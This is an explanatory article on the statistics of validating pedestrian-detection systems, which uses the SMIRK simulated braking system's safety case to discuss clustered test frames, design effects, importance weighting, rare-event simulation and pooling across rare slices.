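SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path. Its developers, a Swedish group of companies and research organisations, published the code and the complete safety case, so outsiders can check what the evidence supports. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the detector missed the pedestrian in 191 of 135,139 images in the main internal test. Few rare slices will ever have that many test images, but the images here show only two simulated people.

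### What the developers tested

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates when the car would hit them. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, part of what the developers call a safety cage, compares the image with the training data and blocks the braking if the object looks too unfamiliar. This should keep the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

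The simulator had eight human characters, and the developers recorded each in the same 616 scenarios at ten frames a second. In 560 of these, the character crosses the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the rest, it moves along the road. The developers used three characters for training, two for internal testing (a casually dressed woman and a man in business-casual clothes), and three for final verification (a businesswoman, a construction worker and a child). No character appears in more than one set. Engineers who had no part in building the detector ran the verification.

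SMIRK's requirements are modest. The detector must find 93% of pedestrians within 80 m and may miss at most 7% within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it may miss the pedestrian at most once. The team adapted these limits from earlier research, not from accident statistics. The 7% limit is 70 times the 0.1% target in the earlier examples, but SMIRK only assists a driver, who can still brake if it misses someone.

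The table shows the missed images in each slice:

| Slice | Internal test, detector alone | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 191 of 135,139 (0.14%) | 4,255 of 202,712 (2.1%) | 7,017 (3.5%) |
| Near (under 50 m) | 172 of 57,946 (0.30%) | 165 of 86,856 (0.19%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| Far (50 m or more) | 0 of 43,547 | 45 of 65,330 (0.07%) | 45 (0.07%) |
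| Running | 48 of 37,852 (0.13%) | 716 of 56,846 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Walking | 143 of 97,287 (0.15%) | 3,538 of 145,866 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| Occluded | 169 of 778 (22%) | 165 of 1,031 (16%) | 226 (22%) |
| Male | 99 of 67,569 (0.15%) | 54 of 67,609 (0.08%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Female | 91 of 67,570 (0.13%) | 74 of 67,569 (0.11%) | 87 (0.13%) |
| Children | none tested | 4,126 of 67,534 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

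The occluded slice contains 0.6% of the internal test images but 88% of the misses. "Occluded" means that the pedestrian touches the edge of the image and may be partly out of view, so the slice does not test detection of people behind parked cars. In most of the missed images of the child, the child is more than 80 m away, beyond the range the requirements cover. Within 80 m, the detector and cage together missed 294 of 50,696 images of the child, or 0.6%.

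On the verification images within 80 m, the cage cut false alarms from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Nearly all the new misses were of the construction worker, probably because no character in the training data wore work clothes.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the requirement on five-frame sequences. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. On the verification data, the detector with its cage had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

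### Three ways to count the same evidence

A confidence bound is about images that the team has not tested, and the right unit to count depends on how those would differ from the tested ones:

| Unit | Internal test | 95% bound if none failed | Child, verification data | 95% bound if none failed | What the bound would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 135,139 | 0.002% | 67,534 | 0.004% | More frames drawn at random from the same scenarios |
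| Scenario | 1,232 | 0.24% | 616 | 0.49% | New crossings by the same characters |
| Character | 2 | 78% | 1 | 95% | New people |

These are the best bounds that a test of this size could give. With the 191 actual misses, the bound by frame is 0.16%. If one missed frame makes a scenario a failure, the bound by scenario could range from below 1%, with the misses in a handful of scenarios, to about 17%, with each miss in a different one. This bound assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real crossings, but the team laid them out on a regular grid, in which as many people run across as walk slowly.

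SMIRK's results show that a bound can be far too low when it counts each frame as a separate test case. In the internal test, the detector found the pedestrian in all 43,547 far images, which gives a bound of 0.007%. On the three new characters in the verification data, its miss rate in the same slice was 0.07%, ten times the bound.

Counting frames can also make a difference between groups look certain when it isn't. With the cage, SMIRK missed male pedestrians in the verification data 30 times as often as female ones. This compares just one construction worker with one businesswoman, but because there are more than 67,000 images of each, a standard test on frames would rule out chance. In the internal test, which used another man and another woman, the miss rates with the cage were 0.16% for the man and 0.15% for the woman.

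The tests of the complete braking system count encounters rather than frames. The team simulated 25 encounters with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25, although in two the pedestrian started so close that the car still hit them. If the 25 were a random sample, the upper bound on the rate of failures to brake would be 11%. The team then repeated the encounters with every number changed by up to 10%, for a total of 50 runs, but the repeats are hardly independent of the originals. The child appears in four of the original 25.

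### The design effect

Counting every frame usually exaggerates the evidence, and counting only encounters can waste some of it. Survey statisticians have a correction that lies between the two, called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of frames per encounter and r is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. If r is 0, missing the stroller in one frame doesn't make the detector more likely to miss it in the next. If r is 1, the detector either finds the stroller in every frame or misses it in every frame.

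The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If the result of each frame has variance v, the number of misses in m independent frames has variance mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different frames. The total variance is mv times the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate.

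Suppose a detector finds the stroller in all 600 labelled boxes of a test set, and the boxes come from 30 encounters with 20 boxes each:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 57 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the bound. The two middle rows are approximate, because the design effect describes variance, while the bound after a clean test depends on the chance of seeing no misses. A common alternative, the beta-binomial model, assigns each encounter its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With r at 0.5, it gives a bound of 2.8% instead of 5.1%.

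The last row needs no such model. When all encounters have the same number of frames, the share of frames that a detector misses can't exceed the share of encounters in which it misses at least one frame. The bound of 9.5% therefore holds for frames too, whatever r is, as long as the encounters are independent.

Published results give an idea of how large r can be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test for language models with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error, the typical sampling error of a score, 3.05 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, 9.3, which implies that r is about 0.54. The 9,622 questions therefore give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

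The correlation also depends on which system is tested. In *Prediction or Persistence?*, Maheshwari (2026) gave several video models the same 27,000 trials, taken from 704 household videos. In each trial, the model had to pick the true continuation of a clip from eleven candidates. Allowing for shared videos made the confidence interval 2.12 times as wide for one model but only 1.1 times as wide for another. With about 38 trials per video, those factors imply within-video correlations of about 0.09 and less than 0.01.

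SMIRK's misses are strongly clustered. In the internal test, the detector alone missed 0.17% of the images of pedestrians within 80 m. Of the 101,564 five-frame sequences, 216 contained two or more misses, compared with about three expected if the misses had been independent.

### Why a clean test cannot reveal the correlation

A test without misses gives no evidence about the correlation, which measures whether misses tend to occur together. A detector that misses 0.5% of frames at random and one that misses 9.5% of strollers from the first frame to the last each have a 5% chance of getting through the 600 boxes without a miss, and their clean results would look the same. The formula for estimating r divides by the variance of the results, which is zero here, so it gives zero divided by zero.

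Engineers then have to argue from the likely causes of failure. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for an automated car's perception system, contrasts two reasons for misjudging an oncoming car's position. Errors due to rain or snow can count as independent from frame to frame, but errors due to how the car's surface reflects will recur in every frame because the surface stays the same. Errors due to a stroller's unusual shape are more like the reflection errors. SMIRK's cage creates correlation by design, because once it has rejected an object as unfamiliar, it keeps rejecting it in later frames.

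Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend assuming that successive errors are correlated unless there are strong arguments against it. Correlation affects the risk as well as the statistics. A detector that misses 10% of frames has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing five in a row if the misses are independent, and a 1 in 10 chance if they are perfectly correlated.

A team could estimate r from the misses of an earlier version of the detector, or raise the confidence cutoff until misses appear and see how they cluster. Either estimate might be wrong for the detector as deployed, as Maheshwari's two models suggest. Without good evidence about r, the team should count encounters.

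### Reporting clustered results

For a rare slice with few or no misses, the clearest report gives the number of encounters, how many of them the detector missed, the exact bound, and the number of frames and distinct objects. Miller similarly advises evaluators to print the number of clusters beside the number of questions. The example would read "no misses in 30 encounters with 30 different strollers (600 boxes), upper bound 9.5%". If all 30 encounters were with the same stroller, the bound would apply only to that stroller.

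When a test finds many misses, two other methods make better use of the frames. One is the clustered standard error, for which Miller gives this formula:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of frames, sᵢ is the result for frame i, and s̄ is the average result. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different frames from the same encounter. If results within an encounter tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

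The other method is to resample whole scenes. A computer draws scenes at random with replacement, keeping all the frames in each, until it has as many scenes as the test set. It recalculates the score, repeats both steps at least a thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval. Drawing single frames instead would make the interval too narrow, and *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) explains the same problem for repeated prompts to language models. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a function that draws whole clusters. *CGOcc* (2026), which predicts what occupies each part of a 3D scene, uses the method on 150 scenes to compare two versions of its model.

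In *RipBench*, Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) apply it to detecting currents that pull swimmers out to sea. Their test set has 9,559 labelled frames from 71 videos. Because models tend to succeed or fail on a whole video, they resample videos rather than frames and treat 71 as the effective sample size. If a model made no errors in any of the 71 videos, the bound on the share of videos with an error would be 4.1%, while counting frames would give 0.03%. The bound for missed currents would be higher, because only half of the dataset's videos show a current.

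When a test produces failures, resampling at several levels can show which unit to use. Maheshwari's trials came from 4,425 stretches of activity in 704 videos of 352 people. For the best model, the margin of error was 0.53 percentage points when resampling by trial, 0.78 by stretch, 1.12 by video and 1.19 by person. Resampling by video therefore accounts for nearly all of the clustering in that dataset. The person can matter much more in other datasets, as SMIRK's construction worker shows.

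Like the normal formula, both methods give an interval of zero width after a clean test. They are also unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% are wrong 8% to 12% of the time. The eight strollers in the nuScenes validation split are far too few. For small clustered tests of language models, Bowyer and colleagues single out a Bayesian interval based on the beta-binomial model. It can handle a clean test, but the result then depends heavily on the evaluator's prior assumptions about r.

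### What simulated images leave unproved

A simulator can supply thousands more perfectly labeled crossings by SMIRK's child at little cost. These would lower the bound based on the number of scenarios, but the bound based on the number of characters would stay at 95% because there would still be only one child. Designing 299 different children and detecting them all would lower that bound to 1%, but only for the kinds of children the designers create, who may differ from children on real streets.

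Almost nothing in SMIRK's scenes changes except the character and the clouds. The road is straight and rural, the weather is clear, the sun is overhead and there is no other traffic. All pedestrians also have the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues warn that the system tests might have turned out differently with more realistic signatures. The only children in the simulator are boys, and none of the eight characters uses a wheelchair or pushes a stroller. The researchers had earlier found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators, so the choice of simulator can matter too.

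RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, says that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle under any circumstances. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), calls this version a minimal product and outlines later versions that would also train on real images and handle curves, weather and several pedestrians at once. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes an extension with 104 sequences of several people crossing, but these are also simulated.

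Simulation is better at finding problems than at proving there are none. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker is worth investigating because *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring organisation AAA on tests of real cars, lists high-visibility clothing among the conditions that may still cause difficulty. A team could follow this up with a few dozen real workers on a test track.

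## What importance weighting does and does not buy

A team can learn more about how its detector handles construction workers by bringing a few dozen of them to a test track. But the car then meets construction workers far more often than it would on the road, so the overall failure rate in the test no longer shows how often the detector fails in ordinary driving. Importance weights correct for this by counting a result for less if its kind of case is more common in the test than in use, and for more if it is less common. The weights turn the results into an estimate for a different mix of cases, but only the extra test cases provide evidence about the rare slice.

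### Looking for rare cases

If one in 10,000 pedestrian encounters involves a stroller, a random sample needs about 30 million encounters to include the roughly 3,000 strollers required for a failure-rate target of 0.1%. A team that looks for strollers needs only those 3,000 encounters, because other pedestrians provide no direct evidence about strollers.

How much work this saves depends on where the team looks for test cases. Searching old recordings saves labelling but not driving. If a car meets one stroller per 100 hours, somebody must have driven 300,000 hours to record 3,000 of them. Driving near playgrounds, where strollers may be 100 times as common, would cut the driving to 3,000 hours, but the sample might no longer be representative.

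The search can also hide the misses that the test should reveal. Suppose the detector misses 1% of strollers, and the team searches its recordings with a similar program that overlooks the same ones. The search finds the other 99%, and the detector passes the test because it detects all of them. Hüger, who used a detector's output to pick out difficult images, warns that tags produced this way may share failure modes with the detector under test. People or a different kind of sensor should therefore do at least part of the searching.

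### Weighting the results

Let p(x) be the probability of meeting case x in use, and q(x) the probability of drawing it in the test. The importance weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If yᵢ is 1 when the detector misses case i and 0 when it finds it, the weighted estimate from n tests is

estimated miss rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives a more general form of this formula and notes that it is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated tests. A team that knows only the relative sizes of the weights divides by their sum instead of n.

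Suppose a team tests 3,000 strollers and 3,000 other pedestrians, with these results:

| Group | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strollers | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 30 | 1% |
| Other pedestrians | 99.99% | 50% | 1.9998 | 3 | 0.1% |

The plain average is 33 misses in 6,000 tests, or 0.55%, which doesn't match the miss rate on any real road. The weighted average, 0.1001%, is a fair estimate of the overall miss rate. But it doesn't show that the detector misses strollers ten times as often as other pedestrians, which is the test's most important finding.

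Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise, because a few results with large weights dominate it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for correcting biased samples, derives the effective sample size formula from another of Kish's design effects, which uses the same idea as his correction for repeated frames. For the 6,000 pedestrians, the effective sample size is about 3,001. The 3,000 strollers add less than one case to it because they hardly affect the overall miss rate. For a claim about strollers alone, the effective sample size is 3,000, because every stroller has the same weight and that weight cancels out of the formula. Weighting cannot raise it above 3,000, so it cannot reduce the number of strollers the claim needs.

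### One in a million overall, one in a hundred for the slice

The overall miss rate is a weighted sum:

overall miss rate = 0.9999 × miss rate for others + 0.0001 × miss rate for strollers

If the detector finds all 300 strollers in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate for strollers is about 1%. Strollers appear in 0.0001 of cases, so they can then add at most one in a million to the bound on the overall rate. Before the test, when the detector might have missed every stroller, they could have added 100 in a million, which is still only a tenth of an overall target of 0.1%.

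A developer could therefore truthfully say that missed strollers add no more than one in a million to the overall miss rate, even if the detector misses nearly one stroller in 100. Testing 300 strollers is more than enough for the overall target, but the team needs ten times as many for a target of 0.1% on strollers themselves.

### A slice with the wrong mix

Weights matter more when the test cases come from the right slice but represent its conditions in different proportions than real use does. Suppose a detector finds the wheelchair user in all 300 test images, each from a separate encounter. Only ten of the images show night scenes, but half of real encounters with wheelchair users happen at night.

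Night scenes make up half of use and one-thirtieth of the test, so each night image has a weight of 15. Each daytime image has a weight of about 0.517. The effective sample size is

(10 × 15 + 290 × 0.517)² / (10 × 15² + 290 × 0.517²) ≈ 39

By the rule of three, 39 clean tests give an upper bound of 7.7%. But this bound can be too low, because the formula for effective sample size assumes that the size of the errors is unrelated to the weights. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, points out this assumption in its derivation, and *balance* calls weights that satisfy it "haphazard". In the wheelchair test, the night images have the largest weights and are also the ones on which a detector is most likely to fail.

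A bound that holds without this assumption takes only a little more work. Let a be the miss rate at night and b the miss rate by day. The overall rate is (a + b)/2, and the chance of a clean test is

(1 − a)^10 × (1 − b)^290

The bound is the highest overall rate for which this chance is still at least 5%. With so few night images, the highest rate comes from putting all the misses at night. Setting b to zero gives a = 25.9%, and the overall rate is half of that:

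| Assumption about the misses | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Equally likely by day and at night | 1.0% |
| Unrelated to the weights (effective sample size of 39) | 7.7% |
| None | 12.9% |

A detector that misses 16% of wheelchair users at night and none by day has an overall miss rate of 8%. It has a 17% chance of passing this test without a miss, which would lead a team to conclude wrongly that its overall miss rate is at most 7.7%. The team had accepted only a 5% chance of that error.

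Adding a million daytime images would leave the bound at 12.9%, but 140 more night images without a miss would lower it to 0.99%. Calculating the bound also requires knowing what share of real encounters happen at night. If that share were 70% instead of 50%, the bound would rise to 18%.

When the test finds a miss, the weights make the estimated miss rate depend heavily on the circumstances of that miss. The estimate is 5% for a single miss at night and 0.17% for a single miss by day. With no misses, the estimate is zero whatever the weights. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines the effective sample size as a ratio of variances, which in this case has the same weakness as the design effect for repeated frames. The bound therefore has to come from the probability that a test finds no misses.

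### Choosing the riskiest images

A team that only wants to find failures needs no weights. Hüger's experiment in August 2026 shows that this can work well, but also that the results can easily mislead. The experiment gave each of 1,000 driving images points for risky conditions, such as 0.23 for a person close to a vehicle, 0.19 for darkness and 0.15 for a small or distant pedestrian. Hüger then ran a small detector on the 200 images with the most points and on 200 random ones. The detector made a critical miss in 98.5% of the high-scoring images and 34.0% of the random ones.

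Much of this increase comes from the definition of a critical miss. A missed pedestrian counts only if the image has at least one risk tag, and 634 of the 1,000 images had none. A random set of 200 should contain about 73 tagged images, and 68 images in the random set had a critical miss. The detector failed on roughly 93% of the tagged images in that set, compared with 98.5% in the risk-guided set. The method saved reviewers from checking untagged images, but it did little to identify which tagged images the detector would fail on.

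The method also could not add night and glare scenes, which the pool lacked. But the selected set did contain many more crowds (12.5%, compared with 2% of the random set) and small pedestrians (83%, compared with 23.5%).

The detector also missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the supposedly harder set (87.3%) than in the random set (95.5%). Hüger explains that the selected images contained more pedestrians and more cases where the detector had found at least one. The tags for crowds, small pedestrians and people near vehicles came from a detector's output, so an image in which it detected nobody could not receive them. Hüger says these figures measure how many failures an audit finds and are not unbiased estimates of the detector's reliability.

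Importance weights could not turn the results from the top 200 images into unbiased estimates. The other 800 images had no chance of selection, so q(x) is zero and their weights are undefined. Hüger suggests that future versions add random images and a quota for each slice. If every image had a known, nonzero chance of selection, the team could search for failures and still estimate the miss rate for the pool.

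### Active testing

In active testing, a program predicts which unlabelled cases are likely to produce errors, selects those more often, and weights the results to estimate the average error over the whole pool. *Active Testing* (2021) found that without the weighting, the estimates clearly overstate a model's error because the program favours hard cases. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a uniform random sample also gives an unbiased estimate, so the weighted method's only advantage is lower variance, which depends on how well the program chooses cases.

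Newer versions try to get more from each label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares methods limited to labeling 100 cases. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) supplements the labels with another model's predictions and derives confidence intervals, but these are valid only as the number of labels becomes large, so they are a weak basis for a safety claim about a slice with few or no misses.

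Active testing also does not solve the main problem with most rare slices, which is a shortage of examples. It reduces the number of labels a team needs, but the validation split of nuScenes has only eight strollers, and choosing which ones to label first does not add any more.

### A small test set for a whole country's driving

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose a small set of cases meant to represent both everyday driving and rare dangers. The full pool contains 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments of human driving in the United States and 90 segments with crashes. The method picks 118 segments spread widely over the range of conditions, then weights each one so that the small set resembles the whole pool.

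This could be a good way to compare two systems on the same cases, but 118 cases are few for proving safety. If they were a random sample with equal weights, passing all of them would only bound a system's crash rate at 2.5% per segment, or one crash every ten minutes. Claiming more requires assuming that a system behaves alike in similar segments. Qian and colleagues measure similarity with 48 features of the car's motion and the nearest vehicle. None of these describes pedestrians, so a drive past a stroller and the same drive past an empty pavement could have identical features.

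### Making rare events common in a simulator

Importance weighting works best in a simulator, where the testers decide how often each event happens and can calculate the weights. With camera images, nobody can calculate the probability of a particular image, so a team can weight only by conditions it has recorded, such as night and day.

Importance weighting can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose a car crashes only when another car cuts in sharply, which happens on one trip in 10,000, and that it crashes on 10% of those trips. If testers simulate 1,000 trips with a sharp cut-in, they will see about 100 crashes. Weighting each crash by 1/10,000 and dividing the total by 1,000 trips gives an estimated crash rate of one in 100,000 trips. Testers would need ten million ordinary simulated trips to see 100 crashes. Importance weighting needs only 1/10,000 as many trips here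 because the testers knew in advance that crashes happen only after sharp cut-ins.

Testers usually don't know in advance where failures are likely, so a computer has to learn it. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trained the simulated cars around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at the worst moments. In one highway simulation, ordinary traffic caused a crash in about one of every 6.3 million 400-metre drives, while the trained traffic caused one in about every 310. After weighting, each crash in the trained traffic counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash.

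The researchers measured how many drives they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. It took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic, enough for about 30 crashes, and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. They checked the result against 234 million ordinary simulated drives, and the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Reaching the same precision took 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

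These speed-ups apply to the conditions the simulator varies. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the behaviour of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left conditions such as weather to future work. If the simulator contains neither strollers nor rain, the method would not reveal that a detector misses strollers in the rain.

### Accurate weights need an accurate traffic model

A weight compares how often something happens in the test with how often it happens in use, so the frequency in use has to be right. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic model built for this purpose. At random moments, a simulated driver overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the frequency of these errors until the simulated crashes matched real ones. The model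 then produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This close match doesn't show that people would react to an automated car as the simulated drivers do.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), the group estimated from about 3,500 test drives that Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. That is one crash every 330 miles, so ordinary simulated traffic would also have exposed the problem fairly quickly. The method would be more useful for a system that rarely crashes.

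The result provides no evidence about failures to detect pedestrians, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the exact position of everything around it. Even so, in a separate set of tests, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

Those separate tests use chosen cases without weights. Autoware passed all 50 cases in which a pedestrian used a crosswalk. If these cases were a random sample, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.8%. Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that Autoware can handle the whole scenario, on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Their own results at a small roundabout give a reason to doubt this assumption. Autoware sometimes got stuck there, but only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it, so a test of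 a slightly different position would have missed the problem.

### From missed frames to crashes

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, included perception when they tested a car that follows another and must brake when the car ahead stops. Simulated images look too different from real ones, so they ran an obstacle detector on real street images and used its results for 37,498 obstacles to train a small neural network to predict when the detector would miss one. The network's inputs were the type of vehicle, its position and angle, and how much of it was hidden. This network replaced the detector in the simulator.

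A crash required a long run of missed frames, and none of the 10,000 ordinary simulations ended in one. The researchers then trained a program to learn when misses matter. It left the detector almost unchanged while the cars were far apart and made it fail more often as they came close. After ten rounds of training with 100 simulations each, 52 of the final 100 ended in a crash. The weighted estimate of the crash probability was about five in a quadrillion.

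Weighting can go badly wrong with a cruder method, in which the detector simply misses half of all frames. With this method, 77 of 100 simulations ended in a crash, more than with the trained program. But nearly all of those crashes involved misses at distances where the real detector almost never fails, so their weights were tiny, and the estimate was about 33 orders of magnitude lower than the trained program's. This worse estimate also looked more precise, with a reported standard error of only 18% of its value, compared with 76% for the trained program's.

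Even the better estimate should not be read as the crash risk of a real car, because it multiplies the miss probabilities of successive frames as if misses were independent once the vehicle's type, position and visibility are known. If one vehicle in a million has a shape or colour that the detector never recognises, the crash probability in this scenario is at least one in a million, which is 200 million times the estimate. The 37,498 obstacles could not rule this out, because even if the detector had found every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 80 in a million. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their network ignores the weather, the time of day and reflections from the road, all of which can affect many frames in a row.

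### When the sampler overlooks a way to fail

An estimate can also be far too low when the program finds one kind of failure and misses another. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove this with a simple example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. To put numbers on their example, suppose that a car leaves its lane if a gust from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations or one from the right exceeds 3.6, and that gusts follow a normal distribution. The true probability of failure is 19 in 100,000, and most of it comes from gusts from the right.

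Suppose the testers know only about gusts from the left, so they centre their simulated gusts on 4 standard deviations from that side. About half of their simulations end in failure, and the weighted estimate settles at 3.2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true value. A gust from the right strong enough to cause a failure would appear less than once in 60 trillion simulations. Its weight would be enormous, so the method is still mathematically unbiased. But in any test that people could run, the estimate is too low and the results look stable.

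Arief and colleagues saw the same fault in an experiment whose failure region they could map. A popular method that concentrated on one part of the region gave estimates about 50% too low, but reported a relative error below 5% in most settings. A version that could cover two parts did well. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) also warns that programs that search for failures may find only one kind, and develops samplers that cover several. In the highway study, Feng and colleagues found that one way of training the traffic raised the number of crashes but made the estimated crash rate too low.

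Another method, splitting, reaches a rare failure in stages. The computer keeps the simulations that come closest to failing, continues from variations of them, and multiplies the proportions that pass each stage. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reports that splitting outperformed importance sampling in tests of several traffic rules. But in the experiment by Arief and colleagues, a version of splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low, so it can have the same fault.

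Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound instead of an estimate. Their method counts every condition as a failure unless simulations have shown it to be safe. It assumes that a system that is safe under one condition is safe under all milder ones. This is reasonable for gusts of wind but may not hold for a detector. SMIRK's detector, for example, did worse on nearby pedestrians than on distant ones in its internal test.

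A more general safeguard is to draw part of the test at random from the cases that occur in use. If half of the simulations are drawn this way, no weight can exceed two, so a single unexpected failure cannot change the estimate much. If 2,995 of these ordinary cases produce no failures, the overall failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, even if the sampler has missed the main kind of failure. To get the same bound for strollers, the team needs 2,995 stroller cases without a failure, drawn in the mix that a car would meet.

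## What pooling across slices does and does not buy

A team with only 100 wheelchair users in its test set usually has thousands of other pedestrians. Pooling means using the results on those pedestrians, or on earlier versions of the detector, to help estimate the miss rate for wheelchair users. It can lower the upper bound on that rate tenfold without any extra tests. But this works only if the detector handles wheelchair users much as it handles other pedestrians, which the team was trying to find out.

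### Three levels of pooling

Suppose the detector found all 100 wheelchair users and missed 20 of 20,000 pedestrians in 19 other slices, a rate of 0.1%.

The simplest method is to merge all the slices into one. Twenty misses in 20,100 tests give an exact 95% upper bound of 0.14% on the miss rate. This bound is valid for the merged group, but wheelchair users make up only 0.5% of it. The bound applies to them only if their miss rate is the same as everyone else's.

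A hierarchical model gives each slice its own miss rate but assumes these rates all come from one common distribution. It uses the variation among the 19 well-tested slices to estimate how far the miss rate for wheelchair users is likely to be from the average. The estimate for each slice lies between its own observed rate and the group's average. This pull towards the average, called shrinkage, is strongest for the slices with the fewest tests. The model is reasonable if, before the test, nobody had grounds to expect the rate for wheelchair users to be more unusual than the rates for other slices. That is hard to argue when engineers chose the slice because they suspected the detector would perform poorly on it.

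A regression predicts a slice's miss rate from its attributes. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of ordinary adults by day, 0.3% of them at night, and 0.2% of wheelchair users by day. Darkness triples the rate and a wheelchair doubles it, so a simple regression predicts 0.6% for wheelchair users at night, without any tests on that slice. This assumes that darkness also triples the rate for wheelchair users. If the detector recognises them mainly by their wheels, which are hard to see in the dark, the true rate could be far higher. The team could add a term for the combination of wheelchair and darkness, but could estimate it only from tests on wheelchair users at night.

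### A worked example

Hierarchical models for miss rates often use the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Its convenience is that test results simply add to the parameters. After k misses in n tests, Beta(a, b) becomes

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

The starting distribution is the prior, and a and b work roughly like earlier misses and earlier detections. Suppose the rates of the other 19 slices vary around 0.1% in the way that Beta(1, 999) describes. After 100 wheelchair users without a miss, the distribution for their miss rate is Beta(1, 1099). The probability that the rate exceeds p is then (1 − p)^1099, and setting this to 0.05 gives the bound:

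p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1099) = 0.27%

| Method | Assumption about wheelchair users | 95% bound after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slice alone | None | 3.0% |
| Hierarchical model | Their rate comes from the same distribution as the others | 0.27% |
| Merging | Their rate equals the others' | 0.14% |

The hierarchical model gives the same bound as 1,099 tests without a failure, but only 100 actual tests involved wheelchair users. With no wheelchair tests, the bound would have been 0.30%.

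If the detector really misses 3% of wheelchair users, it has a 4.8% chance of detecting all 100 in the test. In that case, the pooled bound is too low by a factor of eleven, while the bound from the slice alone is almost exactly right. The Beta(1, 999) prior effectively ruled out the true rate before testing, because it assigned a probability of about one in 16 trillion to miss rates above 3%.

Smaller differences between slices also cause errors. If the true miss rate for wheelchair users is 0.5%, the pooled bound is too low whenever the test finds at most one miss, which happens 91% of the time. The 95% probability attached to a pooled bound depends on the prior being right. If the rates of many slices follow Beta(1, 999), the bounds will be high enough for 95% of slices on average, but the slices where they are too low will be those with unusually high miss rates.

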